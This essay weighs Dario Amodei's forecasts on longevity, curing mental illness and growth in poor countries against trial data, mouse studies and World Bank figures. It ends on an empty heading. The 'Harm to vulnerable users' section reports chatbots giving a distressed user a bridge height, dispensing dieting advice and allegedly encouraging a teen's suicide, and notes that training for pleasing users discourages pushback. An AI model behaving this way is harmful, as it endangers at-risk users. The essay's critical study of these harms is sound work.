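S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension, which they defined as gains of about three years a decade, is implausible this century. Life expectancy rose at that pace for much of the twentieth century.

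A study looked at death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere, from about two and a half years a decade in 1990 to one and a half in the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. Preventing every death before the age of 50 would add a year and a half to life expectancy at most. At 2019 death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in these places would live to 100.

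*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a non-profit that promotes longevity research, reports what Olshansky's team calculated for one more year of life expectancy. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates, close to the 8% predicted by the Gompertz rule. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut. The rule is an approximation, and deaths in the longest-lived groups are probably bunched so closely in extreme old age that each further year requires a larger cut. The team thinks a life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of today's major causes of death.

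They also calculated that if radical life extension had continued in Japan, some 6% of Japanese women would live to 150 and about one in five would live past 120. Olshansky said in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that he hoped readers would find these scenarios ridiculous. Amodei's forecast goes much further, because with an average lifespan of 150, about half of all people would live longer than that.

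Several biologists of ageing replied that the paper extrapolates from a world without anti-ageing drugs. Steven Austad of the University of Alabama at Birmingham called it a compelling account of the recent past. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime campaigner for curing ageing, accepted that without breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine, lifespans will rise by no more than another decade, but said Olshansky's team gave no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. The team had conceded much of this in the paper, writing that the limits "are not brick walls" and that treating ageing itself could move them.

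The two sides therefore agree about what would happen without ageing drugs, and data from 1990 to 2019 can't show whether AI will find any. But the data weaken Amodei's claim that doubling the human lifespan is on trend. Without the trend, his forecast depends on the biology of ageing, which he was prepared to overlook.

Austad and Olshansky bet in 2000 on whether the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad still expects to win, though he says both men agreed that it would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century. Amodei's forecast requires living to 150 to become ordinary, while Austad needs only one person to do it.

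Olshansky would rather see research aim to extend the healthy years of life than its total length. This matters for another of Amodei's claims, that longer lives would rescue Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, by drastically changing the ratio of workers to retired people. The ratio would get worse if people lived to 150 and still retired at 65, since 45 years of work would have to pay for 85 years of retirement. Amodei must be assuming that people would stay healthy and work much longer.

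### What the mice and turtles show

Amodei's claim about rat drugs links to a study of mice, *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan* (Widjaja, Lim and colleagues, 2024). The mice received a monthly injection of an antibody that blocks interleukin-11, a protein that promotes inflammation and becomes more abundant with age. Treatment began at 75 weeks, which the paper compares to about age 55 in humans. The median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died, rose by 22.5% in males and 25% in females.

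That result is impressive for a treatment that began in late middle age, but it falls short of Amodei's claim. It concerns median rather than maximum lifespan, it reaches only the bottom of his range, and the researchers say the size of the effect "remains to be fully determined". Better support came a few months after his essay, in 2025, when researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the cancer drug trametinib together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%.

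If a drug lengthened human life by the same proportion as the antibody lengthened the lives of female mice, life expectancy would rise from 80 to 100. Reaching 150 would take about three such drugs whose effects multiplied perfectly, and the effects of drugs that act on the same few cell processes rarely do.

Results in mice may also overstate how much such drugs would extend human life, because old mice often die of cancer. In this study 22 of 36 untreated mice had visible tumours at death, against 3 of 19 treated ones. If the antibody works largely by preventing tumours, the comparable gain in humans is what curing cancer would add, about three years of life. But the treated mice were also stronger, less frail and better at handling sugar than untreated mice of the same age, which cancer prevention alone would not explain.

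Turtles are weaker evidence, because they show only that an animal can live for a very long time. The bowhead whale, which can probably live past 200, shows the same for a mammal, but neither animal shows how many changes a human body would need. Evolution made such changes throughout the body over millions of years, while a drug has to work in an adult whose body has already developed.

The average human lifespan has risen, but the maximum has barely moved. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has verifiably lived longer. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021), a leading advocate of rapamycin, reads this as a sign that medicine has treated diseases but not ageing, since drugs and diets that slow ageing do raise the maximum in animals. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites a less hopeful estimate, based on blood tests, that markers of ageing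 would run out of control between the ages of 120 and 150, even in ideal conditions. That limit applies to people whose ageing has not been treated, so it does not refute Amodei's claim that humans are "manifestly" not near a limit, but it does make "manifestly" too strong.

### Escape velocity

De Grey wrote about the idea in a 2004 essay, *Escape Velocity*. A person reaches escape velocity when medicine adds more than a year to her remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Suppose she has 30 years left. If medicine adds three months each year, she will live another 40 years, and if it adds six months, another 60. If it adds twelve, her expected death never gets closer.

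Life expectancy at birth for men in Europe's leading regions rises by about two and a half months a year, and adults gain less. A tenfold speed-up would raise the gain at birth to about 25 months a year. On Amodei's assumptions, escape velocity would therefore arrive during the compressed century, before lifespans reached 150. A decade of the speed-up would add about 21 years, but escape velocity would continue afterwards only if progress stayed at least five times as fast as today.

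### How anyone would know

Amodei admits in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it. Someone aged 30 in 2036 would not reach 150 until 2156. Official life expectancy is calculated as if current death rates will last, so it would jump as soon as those rates fell far enough. But a drug that slows ageing lowers death rates only gradually.

A drug that slows ageing would lower death rates only gradually. If 70-year-olds with a 2% chance of dying in the next year took a drug that halved the speed of ageing from the first dose, their death rate after four years would be only 16% lower than that of an untreated group. By the standard formula for survival trials, researchers would need about 45,000 people to detect the difference in four years, or about 2,200 in ten. Slow endpoints also delay prevention trials, but trials of ageing drugs are the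 most extreme case.

There is still little evidence in people. A trial called PEARL gave healthy older adults low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. They tolerated it well, but it did not reduce deep belly fat, which the trial was designed to measure. A drug from the company resTORbio that acts on the same pathway failed to prevent chest infections in older people in a large trial in 2019. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to fund a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. Companies are testing antibodies against interleukin-11 for diseases that scar the organs, but these trials do not measure ageing. The MRC Laboratory of Medical Sciences (2024) reported that early data suggest the antibodies are safe.

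The best evidence that a drug can lengthen older people's lives may come from semaglutide, which was not designed to treat ageing. In its large heart trial, 19% fewer patients died of any cause on the drug than on placebo. By the Gompertz rule, that reduction would add about two and a half years to life expectancy if it were lifelong and also applied to people without heart disease.

Bolder treatments, such as cellular reprogramming, are at an earlier stage. Reprogramming switches on genes that return an adult cell to a younger state, but if pushed too far, it erases the cell's identity and can cause tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, written by bioethicists including a specialist in cancer cells, expresses doubt that anyone can do this throughout the body without serious side effects.

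### A biomarker that nobody can game

Amodei guesses that the most important missing piece is a reliable biomarker of ageing that is not "Goodhart-able". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, grey hair is a fair guide to age, but a treatment that only changed hair colour would not lengthen life.

The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks. Chemical tags build up on some parts of a person's DNA and disappear from others with age, and a computer model can estimate age from the pattern to within a few years. Nobody knows how many of these tags cause ageing and how many just accompany it. The CALERIE trial tested eating less for two years in about 220 people, and those in the diet group cut their calories by about 12%. One clock showed them ageing 2 to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no effect. Either the diet did very little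 or some of the clocks are wrong, and the trial was too short for researchers to tell which by counting deaths.

Drug developers have made this kind of mistake with better-understood measures. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which raised HDL by about 70%. In a trial of 15,000 people that was cut short in 2006, 93 patients on the drug died, against 59 on the comparison treatment.

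Powerful AI would make this problem easier to study but also worse. If a million AI researchers search for whatever lowers an ageing clock's reading, they will find treatments that slow ageing, but also treatments that only change the tags the clock measures, and there may be many more of the second kind. Amodei is right to require, among other things, that the measure be hard to game.

Checking whether a marker tracks ageing itself takes several drugs that work in different ways. If the marker predicts how long treated animals live whichever drug they had, it probably does. Mice live for only two or three years, so laboratories could run hundreds of these comparisons side by side within Amodei's decade. In people, researchers could measure candidate markers in blood samples stored from old trials of statins and blood pressure drugs. But those drugs slow heart disease, and no finished trial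 has shown that a drug slows ageing in people, so researchers could not check a marker of human ageing until they had the first drug that works.

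## The forecast that most mental illness can be cured

Psychiatry lacks reliable biomarkers too. No blood test or scan can diagnose depression or schizophrenia, so psychiatrists rely on what patients tell them and how patients behave. Amodei still expects powerful AI to compress a century of progress in this field into five to ten years. He guesses that depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) will all become very treatable, though he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

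Amodei reasons as he does for the rest of biology, and guesses that medicine was on track to cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI. The data so far show little sign of this. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated that the healthy years lost to mental disorders per person, adjusted for age, fell by only about 1% between 1990 and 2019. People may have become more willing to report symptoms, which would hide some progress, but unlike cancer, mental illness has no clear downward trend to project forward.

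Amodei expects progress along four routes:

- **Drugs and genetics.** AI would invent more drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers, and help find the genes that raise the risk of mental illness.
- **Measuring and controlling neurons.** New tools would record many individual neurons in a living brain and change what they do.
- **Computational neuroscience.** Ideas from AI would help explain how psychosis or depression arises in a network of neurons.
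- **Behavioural treatment.** AI would develop new therapies, help patients stick to existing ones, and act as an "AI coach" that studies how people deal with others and helps them do it better.

### Seventy years of psychiatric drugs

The first modern psychiatric drugs came largely from luck. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried lithium on manic patients in the late 1940s after noticing that it calmed guinea pigs. In 1952 doctors in Paris gave psychotic patients chlorpromazine, a drug meant for surgery. One of the first antidepressants was a tuberculosis drug, and another had failed as an antipsychotic. Also in 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how neurons fire, but their work played no part in the discovery of chlorpromazine. Amodei cites advances like theirs as proof of how far neuroscience came in the twentieth century.

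Most later antipsychotics block the same dopamine receptor as chlorpromazine. In September 2024 the FDA approved Cobenfy, the first schizophrenia drug in decades to work in a different way. Its main ingredient, xanomeline, eased psychotic symptoms in Alzheimer's patients in the 1990s but upset their stomachs. Cobenfy adds an old bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. This supports Amodei's view that some discoveries are delayed for years until someone has a clever idea. But two months after the approval, an AbbVie drug that acts on one of the same receptors failed to beat placebo in two phase 2 trials.

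Animal tests help less with mental illness than in most of medicine, since a mouse can't report symptoms such as hearing voices. Researchers often test antidepressants by timing how long a mouse struggles in water before it floats, but they disagree about whether floating has anything to do with despair.

### What genes predict about one person

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 80% of the variation in risk of schizophrenia. The largest genetic study, published in *Nature* in 2022, compared 76,755 people who had the illness with 243,649 who did not, and found 287 regions of the genome that affect the risk. Each has a tiny effect, so researchers add up many variants into a polygenic score, which accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk.

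The 1% of people with the highest scores had 5.6 times the odds of schizophrenia of everyone else. About one person in 100 develops the illness, so the risk for this group is roughly 5%.

Amodei thinks embryo screening will probably prevent most of these diseases. Under the usual model of inherited risk, if a couple with average risk chose the embryo with the lowest genetic risk score out of five, their child's chance of schizophrenia would fall by half, from about 1% to 0.5%. About 200 couples would have to go through IVF to prevent one case. The real gain is probably smaller, because these scores tend to predict less well between siblings than between strangers. Couples with a family history of the illness would benefit more.

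Larger studies will improve the scores, but only up to a point, because when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other develops it less than half the time. Amodei also mentions the danger of unknowingly selecting against good traits that share genes with a disease, although he says recent studies suggest the overlap is smaller than people thought.

### Recording neurons in living people

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Functional MRI, the usual brain scan, tracks changes in blood flow in blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. To record single neurons, surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain. They have recorded hundreds of neurons at once during operations that patients needed anyway, and Neuralink has implanted devices with 1,024 electrodes in paralysed people.

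Researchers can record far more in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a dataset that combines the responses of more than 75,000 neurons with a map of their connections. Making the map meant cutting the brain into thin slices, so nobody can map a living patient's brain this way. Amodei mentions a more distant idea, molecular ticker tapes, in which molecules inside each neuron would record its firing.

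Doctors can already stimulate the brain through implanted electrodes, but they have had trouble knowing where and when to do it. In a trial of 90 people with severe depression, 20% of those with the current switched on had improved substantially after six months, against 17% of those with it switched off. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a more precise approach. They recorded one woman's brain activity for ten days, found a pattern that accompanied her worst symptoms, and implanted a device that stimulated another area whenever the pattern appeared. Her depression went into remission within months. Amodei hopes better measurement will make this kind of treatment possible, but the team reported on only one patient, and the treatment required brain surgery.

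### Do artificial networks explain brains?

Amodei thinks AI research already helps neuroscience. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and he argues that experiments are much easier to run on an artificial network than on a brain. He strongly suspects that the details of how single neurons communicate will not matter for most of the interesting questions.

His example is a mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and then in the brains of mice. Some units in image-recognition networks respond when fine detail lies on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. Ding and colleagues found something similar in mouse neurons. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded how the neurons responded, and trained a network to predict those responses. They then used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that should all excite it strongly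 but differ from one another as much as possible. When they tested these images on the same neurons, the responses averaged about 75% of the strongest expected response, compared with a predicted 85%.

Many of the neurons divided their field of view into two parts. They needed a fixed pattern in one part, but in the other they responded to almost any piece of a particular texture, usually a finer one. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the artificial units and may be a feature that brains and AI systems share. Amodei's word, "rediscovered", is slightly stronger.

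The method may matter more than the resemblance. The team used a computer to search 41 million patches of natural images, far more than a mouse could look at, and checked the predictions in live animals. This is a good example of AI replacing slow experiments. A similar model of psychosis would need recordings from patients, which nobody can make on that scale.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much such resemblances show. They often judge a network by how well its activity predicts brain activity. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos, and found that very different models scored about equally well. Some predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity did. The team then looked at how similar each visual area is to all the others, a pattern that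 hardly varies from person to person. Even the top models often failed to reproduce this pattern.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, ran a stricter test on language models. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the model's features predicted brain activity better than simple measures did, but in none of those 196 did they also beat controls such as random numbers or the model's own features shifted in time. The test is demanding, and the result covers only the recordings and models analyzed. Jia does not claim that language models can never match brains.

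These results weaken one of Amodei's suggestions in particular. He wants neuroscientists to pay less attention to the details of a trained network and more to its objective (what it learned to do), because a simple objective and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. But if networks trained for different objectives predict the brain equally well, we can't tell from the scores which objective the brain has. Some critics also question the common assumption that evolution optimised vision for classifying objects, according to *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026). Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain works.

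### AI as a therapist

Behavioural treatment is the only one of the four routes in which AI already treats large numbers of people. The best-known trial is of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that the team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, then randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

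Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlights an average fall of 51% in the depression symptoms of Therabot users. But people on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points among those still waiting, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The difference between the groups was still large, with an effect size of about 0.9.

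The effect size here is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by how much scores typically vary from person to person. At 0.4, the average treated patient does better than about two thirds of the comparison group.

Reviews that combine many chatbot trials find smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten trials with 1,301 people, but no effect on anxiety across eight trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an average effect of 0.46 on depression across 11 trials, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero. Many of these chatbots were simpler than Therabot.

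It is also unclear how long the benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. In the newest study, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that giving expectant and new mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. Many of these mothers may have had few symptoms to reduce, since about one woman in eight has symptoms of depression around the time of a birth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*).

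Results from human therapists help show how much an AI therapist could achieve. HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) describes a trial in which 334 depressed adults received either usual care or nine sessions by instant message with a therapist. The effect size was 0.43 after six months. If a therapy achieves about 0.4 when the best human therapists deliver it, an AI that delivers it perfectly won't cure most patients, and a cure would need a better therapy. Current chatbots still struggle to deliver existing therapies. Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026) reports that a chatbot scored well on empathy but did not consistently adapt its techniques to the person.

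The stronger case for AI therapy is that it could reach people who get no treatment now. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* cites an estimate that only 52% of American adults with a mental illness received treatment in 2024. A cheap treatment with a modest effect could do a lot of good among the other 48%.

### Harm to vulnerable users

Chatbot trials usually exclude people at high risk of suicide and supervise the other participants, but the public uses chatbots without these protections. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written.

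In 2023 an American eating disorders charity withdrew its chatbot after the bot gave dieting advice. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him; the company denies responsibility. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. The estimate shows how many people a mistake could reach, but not that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts, because people in distress may turn to them for help.

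To test how chatbots respond to warning signs, a Stanford team posed as a person who had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*. One therapy chatbot offered sympathy and then gave the height of a bridge. Talkspace says it trained its new chatbot on thousands of risk scenarios, including this question. That is sensible, but the question no longer tests whether that chatbot would notice an unfamiliar hint. In a separate experiment that *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites, 34.4% of conversations between popular character chatbots and simulated vulnerable users left the users measurably worse. The rate among real people could be quite different.

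Nick Haber, who led the Stanford work, blames the way developers train AI to be helpful, and says a therapist sometimes has to push back. Amodei's AI coach faces the same problem. To help people improve, it has to tell them things they don't want to hear, but a company that earns money from subscriptions has a reason to keep them pleased.

### Why a cure is hard to measure

Doctors diagnose major depression from symptoms rather than from a physical measurement, such as a virus count or the size of a tumour. A patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. 227 combinations of symptoms qualify, and two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Clinicians also often disagree about who has the condition. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, their agreement on major depression scored 0.28, where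 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If depression is several diseases, a drug that cures one of them could look weak in a trial that includes patients with all of them.

Patients also improve on placebo. Marc Stone of the FDA and colleagues combined 232 antidepressant trials with more than 73,000 participants. On a 52-point scale, patients on the drugs improved by 9.8 points and those on placebo by 8.0. A gap that small takes a large trial to detect. The number of patients needed in each group is about

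15.7 ÷ (effect size)²

A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect size of 0.3, which is typical of antidepressants. If a cure took patients from 24 points to 4 on a depression scale while placebo took them to 16, and scores typically varied by 8 points, the effect size would be 1.5 and seven people per group would be enough. Most antidepressant trials last only six to eight weeks, so they give results much sooner than trials for cancer or Alzheimer's. Showing that a cure lasts would take years, though, since about half of those who recover from a first depression have another.

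Small trials work only if patients can't tell which treatment they are getting. In the trials of MDMA (ecstasy) for PTSD, most patients could tell, which was one of the objections raised before the FDA declined to approve it in August 2024. Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list have the same problem, because patients know whether they are using a chatbot or waiting. Expectations affect the ratings too. TechTarget describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read the same therapy messages, and those who believed a chatbot had written them found them more judgmental.

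### Better than healthy

Amodei also expects drugs, light or magnetic fields to help people who aren't ill but are quick to anger, easily distracted, or often drowsy or fearful. He thinks people could have more moments of inspiration, compassion, love and meditative peace, because some people already have them often and certain drugs can trigger them. Those two facts are evidence that such states are possible, but not that people could have them every day without losing something else.

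Scientists can learn how to make someone calmer without learning whether that person is better off calm. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and removing it was partly a change in values. Until 2013 their manual had a rule against diagnosing major depression in the first two months after a bereavement, and many psychiatrists objected when a new edition dropped it. Amodei's list includes people who "react badly to change". Some of them may be anxious by temperament, but others may be right that the change is bad for them.

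He describes the goal as "cognitive and mental freedom", which suggests that each person would choose for themselves. That is reasonable for an adult who wants to be less fearful, but it works less well when parents choose an embryo's temperament or an employer expects staff to take a drug for concentration. A drug could also change what a person values, so she might approve of the result only because she had taken it.

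## Spreading health and growth to poor countries

Amodei's medical forecasts are about inventing treatments. He considers delivering them to poor countries a separate and harder problem. In his essay, he notes that income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made the United States richer but did little for sub-Saharan Africa.

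Amodei guesses that within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, about half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries. His goal is for the developing world to be much healthier by then than rich countries are today. He also describes a "dream scenario" for the same period, in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. He hopes for a second Green Revolution as well, repeating the twentieth century's jump in crop yields.

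Amodei is less confident here than in biology, partly because institutions are weak and corruption and poverty make each other worse. He gave another reason in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In rich countries, he said, a good drug makes so much money that regulators can hardly stop it. He worries more about places without working markets, where he thinks cures will not arrive on their own.

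### Half the benefits within a decade

Amodei is most hopeful about health because governments have wiped out a disease before. The World Health Organization stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because every patient had a visible rash, no animal carried the virus, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected people for years. Even so, the last natural case came 181 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

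Polio, which Amodei counts as nearly eradicated, is harder to wipe out because most infected people have no symptoms and children need several doses. The campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. In 2024 doctors recorded 99 cases of wild polio, up from 12 the year before, and about 300 more from vaccine strains that had mutated.

Drugs that already exist are a better test of his 50% estimate. Cures for hepatitis C went on sale in 2013, and a generic course now costs about $60. The World Health Organization estimated that by the end of 2022 only about 20% of people with the infection had taken them, largely because most did not know they had it. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996, but it took until 2016 for half of all people with HIV to get treatment, even with billions of dollars a year from donors.

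Amodei's forecast covers five to ten years, and researchers will need some of that time to discover and test the treatments. A drug that finished its trials in year six would have at most four years to reach the poorest countries. His forecast is more likely to come true if much of the benefit comes early, from better use of existing medicines.

New medicines can reach poor countries quickly when someone pays for them. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, reached Zambia and Eswatini in November 2025, five months after the US approved it. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. Donors and price negotiations made this possible, and smarter logistics would have added little.

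The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that worldwide health aid fell by 21% in 2025, to about $39 billion, mostly because of American cuts. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the American cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. The number could be much lower if other donors or the countries themselves replace the money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei credited PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, and the Gates Foundation with saving tens of millions of lives. He also said that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

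### People who refuse

Amodei also worries about an "opt-out problem", in which some people refuse AI's benefits, as some now refuse vaccines. If those who most need help with decisions refuse the tools that would provide it, they will fall further behind and could become an underclass. He thinks it would be wrong to force anyone, and hopes AI can help explain the science. He expects the problem to fade because individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technology. He says the technologies that really get stuck are those that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power.

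That distinction is a problem for the cheapest delivery methods he suggests. One is to release mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that stops them from carrying disease. In a randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, this cut dengue cases by 77%. Another is a gene drive, a genetic change that mosquitoes pass to nearly all their offspring, which could wipe out a species that carries malaria. Amodei likes these methods because they replace millions of separate treatments with one or a few central actions, but these need a government's consent. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military rulers halted Target Malaria, a project working towards gene drives, days after it released mosquitoes with a simpler modification.

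### Trials in schools and clinics

AI could also help by supplying expertise where doctors and teachers are scarce. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that this is AI's main promise for poor countries, since training enough specialists can take generations. The report describes several tests of current tools.

| Country and tool | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana: a maths tutor that works by text message, used for an hour a week over eight months | Nearly a year of extra learning, for about $5 per pupil | Whether the gain lasts |
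| Kenya: a chatbot for mothers, tested in a randomised trial at 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often | Whether fewer mothers and babies died |
| Bangladesh: AI-supported imaging for eye damage from diabetes | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day | How many kept their sight |
| Kenya: an adviser for small businesses on WhatsApp | Only businesses that were already doing well benefited | How to help the rest |
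| Nigeria: a tool to support medical decisions | It recommended too many laboratory tests | Whether local data would fix this |

The result from Ghana is impressive for the price. But a "year of learning" is not much in places where schools teach little, and in sub-Saharan Africa 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. A stronger model would probably give better lessons, but pupils would still need a phone and an adult to make sure they use it.

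Tests of AI in clinics usually don't measure patients' health. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran one study that did, covering almost 40,000 visits. They reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, perhaps because most people with minor illnesses recover anyway.

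The failures came mostly from a poor fit with local conditions. The Nigerian tool was trained on data from rich countries, where doctors order more tests. Another tool, which detects eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. Powerful AI could probably work out what a Lagos clinic can afford, but it would still need usable photographs to check for eye damage.

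### Who uses AI now

New technology is reaching poor countries faster than it used to. The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, though they have about three quarters of the world's people.

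The poorest countries are much further behind. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than two in every thousand people there were using it. China was the only developing country among the 20 with the highest rates, and the World Bank estimated China's rate from the use of Chinese AI services.

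A 2026 survey of firms found a narrower gap. About a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

Few people in these countries who don't use AI have opted out in Amodei's sense. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, and two thirds lack consistent internet access. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so.

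### What 20% growth would do

In Amodei's dream scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current income per head in five to ten years, and much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level. At 20% annual growth, income reaches about 2.5 times its starting level in five years and 6.2 times in ten.

| Starting income per head | After 5 years at 20% | After 10 years at 20% | After 10 years at 10% |
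|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (sub-Saharan Africa) | $5,000 | $12,400 | $5,200 |
| $2,700 (roughly India) | $6,700 | $16,700 | $7,000 |
| $5,000 (roughly Indonesia) | $12,400 | $31,000 | $13,000 |
| $12,000 | $29,900 | $74,300 | $31,100 |

China's income per head is about $13,000, so the claim about Africa is roughly right for ten years but not for five. The ten-year result assumes that the 20% growth is per person. If Amodei means growth of the whole economy, Africa's population growth of about 2.5% a year would hold income per head to about $9,700 after ten years.

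His claim about catching up with the United States is weaker. A country needs to start at about $12,000 per head to reach $75,000 in ten years. China and Mexico would get there, but India, Indonesia and most other poor countries would not. The claim holds up better after adjusting for the lower prices in poor countries. By that measure, Indonesia already has about $16,000 per head and would pass the US figure of about $86,000 within the decade. India would come close, and Africa would still be far behind.

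No large economy has grown nearly this fast for a decade. Amodei cites the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. China grew at a similar pace for about three decades, the fastest sustained growth of any large country. Ten years at 10% multiplies income by only 2.6. Guyana's economy grew by at least 20% every year from 2020 to 2024, but the country has fewer than a million people and had just begun to pump oil.

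The investment required is one obstacle to fast growth. Countries typically need about $3 of buildings, machines and roads for every $1 of yearly output. To grow by 20% a year, a country would have to invest 60 cents of each dollar it produces in new capital, and perhaps 15 cents more to replace what wears out. That is three quarters of its income, while China's investment peaked at a little under half. Foreign money or much cheaper machines could reduce the burden, and AI might help make machines cheaper.

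Amodei may also be counting some growth twice. He attributes 10% annual growth to better economic decisions, on the East Asian model, and another 10% to the spread of technology. But the East Asian planners succeeded largely by bringing in foreign machines and methods, so their 10% already included the spread of technology. His "AI finance ministers" would also need to persuade human officials, and good advice does little where those officials profit from bad policy. AI can help expose such officials, though, and federal auditors in Brazil use it to predict which local governments are most likely to be corrupt.

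The World Bank's forecasts are much lower. According to *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for the Bank's report, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This resembles Amodei's claim but mostly refers to spreading expertise. In the report's most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, which would make incomes about 8% higher after ten years. Rich countries' growth rises by three times as many percentage points in the same scenario, from 1.2% to 3.6%. These estimates are for this decade, so they are a poor guide to what powerful AI could do, but they suggest that rich countries would gain first.

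### Whether factories can still make countries rich

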